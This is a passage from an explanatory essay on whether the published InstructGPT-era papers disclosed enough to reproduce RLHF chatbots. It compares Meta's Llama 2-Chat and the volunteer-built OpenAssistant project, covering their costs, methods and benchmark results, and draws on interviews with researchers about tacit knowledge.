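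Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, more than eight times as many as Anthropic had released. Interconnects, extrapolating from public contracts, estimates that they cost $6 million to $10 million, or about $4 to $7 each. *The Economics of Alignment*, a personal blog post, uses $0.30 to $0.67 per comparison, which would make the total less than $1 million. The higher estimate is more believable because Meta's labelers wrote the prompts as well as judging the replies, the conversations averaged almost four turns, and the lower estimate excludes management and quality control.

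Meta also changed the method. It trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and made use of how strongly labelers preferred a reply:

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m)

The margin m is larger when the labeler called the chosen reply "significantly better" than when the two were close. With m = 1, two replies must score one point further apart to produce the same loss as without the margin. During PPO, the safety score replaced the helpfulness score if the prompt was risky or the safety score fell below 0.15.

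Meta did most of its reinforcement learning without PPO. For the first four versions of Llama 2-Chat, it sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned the model on those answers. This resembles OpenAI's FeedME, except that a reward model chose the answers instead of labelers. After the fourth version, Meta also ran PPO on the model fine-tuned this way.

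When Meta repeated the process, the third version of the model, trained only on answers from the second, got worse at writing poems that rhyme. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data fixed this. Meta's researchers also found that demonstrations from different vendors led to models of markedly different quality, so even a company with Meta's budget could have bought data that produced a worse model.

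Meta's own reward models scored Llama 2-Chat above ChatGPT in both helpfulness and safety after the third version, before any PPO. Those scores might have been biased toward the chatbot trained against them, so Meta also used GPT-4 as a judge, and the final version won more than 60% of the time. The lead was smaller with human raters. Across about 4,000 prompts, the largest model won 36% of the time against ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%.

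Meta's model and ChatGPT tied, under conditions that favored Meta's. The prompts included no coding or reasoning, and agreement among raters was low when models were closely matched. But the comparison used a March 2023 version of ChatGPT, not the one from launch. Some of Meta's researchers had at first preferred demonstrations and distrusted reinforcement learning as unstable, but they came to call it "highly effective", particularly for its cost.

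### OpenAssistant, with 13,500 volunteers

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to collect the data without paying contributors. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated messages on a website, earning points and places on a leaderboard. The dataset contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages, a few thousand of them synthetic. It includes 69,614 replies written in the role of the assistant, more than five times the number of demonstrations used to train InstructGPT.

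The project took its three training stages from the InstructGPT paper but had to supply the labeling website, the guidelines and the moderators itself. It used base models that became available only in 2023, so it couldn't have produced the same chatbots in November 2022. Volunteers also brought their own biases. In a survey of contributors, 89% identified as male, and the median age was 26.

The data worked well for supervised fine-tuning, but the RLHF stage was disappointing. These are results for chatbots based on Meta's first LLaMA model, with 30 billion parameters, and for ChatGPT:

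| Model | Chat rating (Elo) | OpenAI Evals | Coding (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 979 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| RLHF | 1068 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| ChatGPT | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |

In Elo, the rating system used in chess, a lead of 89 points means that the RLHF model should beat the supervised one about 63% of the time. That is a real improvement, but the RLHF model was worse at coding, and InstructGPT had beaten its supervised model 73% of the time. The chat rating should also be read with some caution, because one of the project's supervised models, based on Falcon 40B, reached 1192, well above ChatGPT, but scored only 0.26 on OpenAI Evals and 0.09 on coding.

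Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF didn't bring the uniform gains reported for InstructGPT, and they suspect the reward model's training data was the cause. OpenAI's labelers had ranked answers written by its models, whereas OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked messages written by one another, because the project was already collecting those rankings for quality control. The reward model therefore learned to tell better human writing from worse, but it was then used to score answers from a chatbot, which makes different mistakes than people do.

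If they are right, the problem didn't come from a missing detail in the papers, because OpenAI had published both its procedure and the reason for it. The volunteers worked for free, but to rank the right text, the project would have needed a working chatbot first and then another round of collection, which it planned to do later.

### Was the recipe enough?

Llama 2-Chat is the best evidence that the papers disclosed enough to reproduce RLHF. Meta copied the main steps and many settings from them, and evidently managed without the details they left out. None of Meta's additions depended on a secret.

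In a December 2025 interview summarized in TeamDay's *John Schulman*, Schulman estimated that a few people with full hindsight could have built something at the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. This suggests that knowledge was a greater barrier than money. But full hindsight includes everything OpenAI learned by trial and error, so his estimate doesn't show that the papers contained that knowledge.

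In a 2024 interview, Patel asked Schulman whether skill in this kind of training protects a company from competitors. Schulman thought it did to some extent, because the work takes many skilled people and "a lot of tacit knowledge and organizational knowledge". The 30 examples that stopped false claims about sending email illustrate this, as do the differences Meta found between vendors and OpenAssistant's choice of what to rank. In each case the method was public, but someone had to notice a problem in the data and know what to do about it.

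Lambert likewise says that good preference data requires repeated training, highly detailed instructions and hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. This roughly matches the cost estimate for InstructGPT, and many companies could have afforded it. Cost alone would have stopped most university groups, but not Google or Meta.

The argument has continued more recently, though about a much longer training process than the one behind ChatGPT. On a 2026 podcast (Fridman, *Transcript for State of AI in 2026*), the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka expected budgets and hardware, not proprietary ideas, to separate the leading companies, because researchers keep changing jobs. Those researchers bring unwritten skill as well as published methods, so his reason is weak support for the view that papers are sufficient. Lambert agreed that ideas move freely but saw human effort and company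 culture as the bottleneck.

Josh McGrath works on this kind of training at OpenAI. According to the notes to his interview, Latent Space's *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1* (2025), the real innovation is in data quality, trustworthy training signals and efficient use of tokens, not in optimization methods. PPO had been the most intimidating part of the InstructGPT paper for outsiders, but Meta trained four versions of its model without it.

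A well-funded team starting in November 2022 could probably have built a helpful chatbot on GPT-NeoX or BLOOM within a year. It would have had to collect several rounds of its own comparisons, and the chatbot would still have been clearly worse than ChatGPT at facts and code. With a base model as good as GPT-3.5, the same team could plausibly have come close to ChatGPT. The papers explained how to organize the training, but the team would have had to learn which data to buy from its own failures.

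Developers now have more to copy. In November 2024, the Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3, a project Lambert helped lead, with its training data, code, settings, evaluation tools and finished models. It starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, which is also free. Its developers used an AI model to make most of the preference judgments and trained directly on these comparisons, without a separate reward model. Interconnects' *the state of post training 2025* cites better knowledge, easier study and cheaper alternatives as reasons for optimism about open replications of newer systems.

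AI judges have also weakened the advantage of owning data. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, argues in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that competitors can now use AI to recreate proprietary datasets without repeating the original labor. Schulman expected smaller companies to train on the output of other companies' models, or use those models as judges, even though the terms of service forbid it. In November 2022 the obvious model to use was OpenAI's own.
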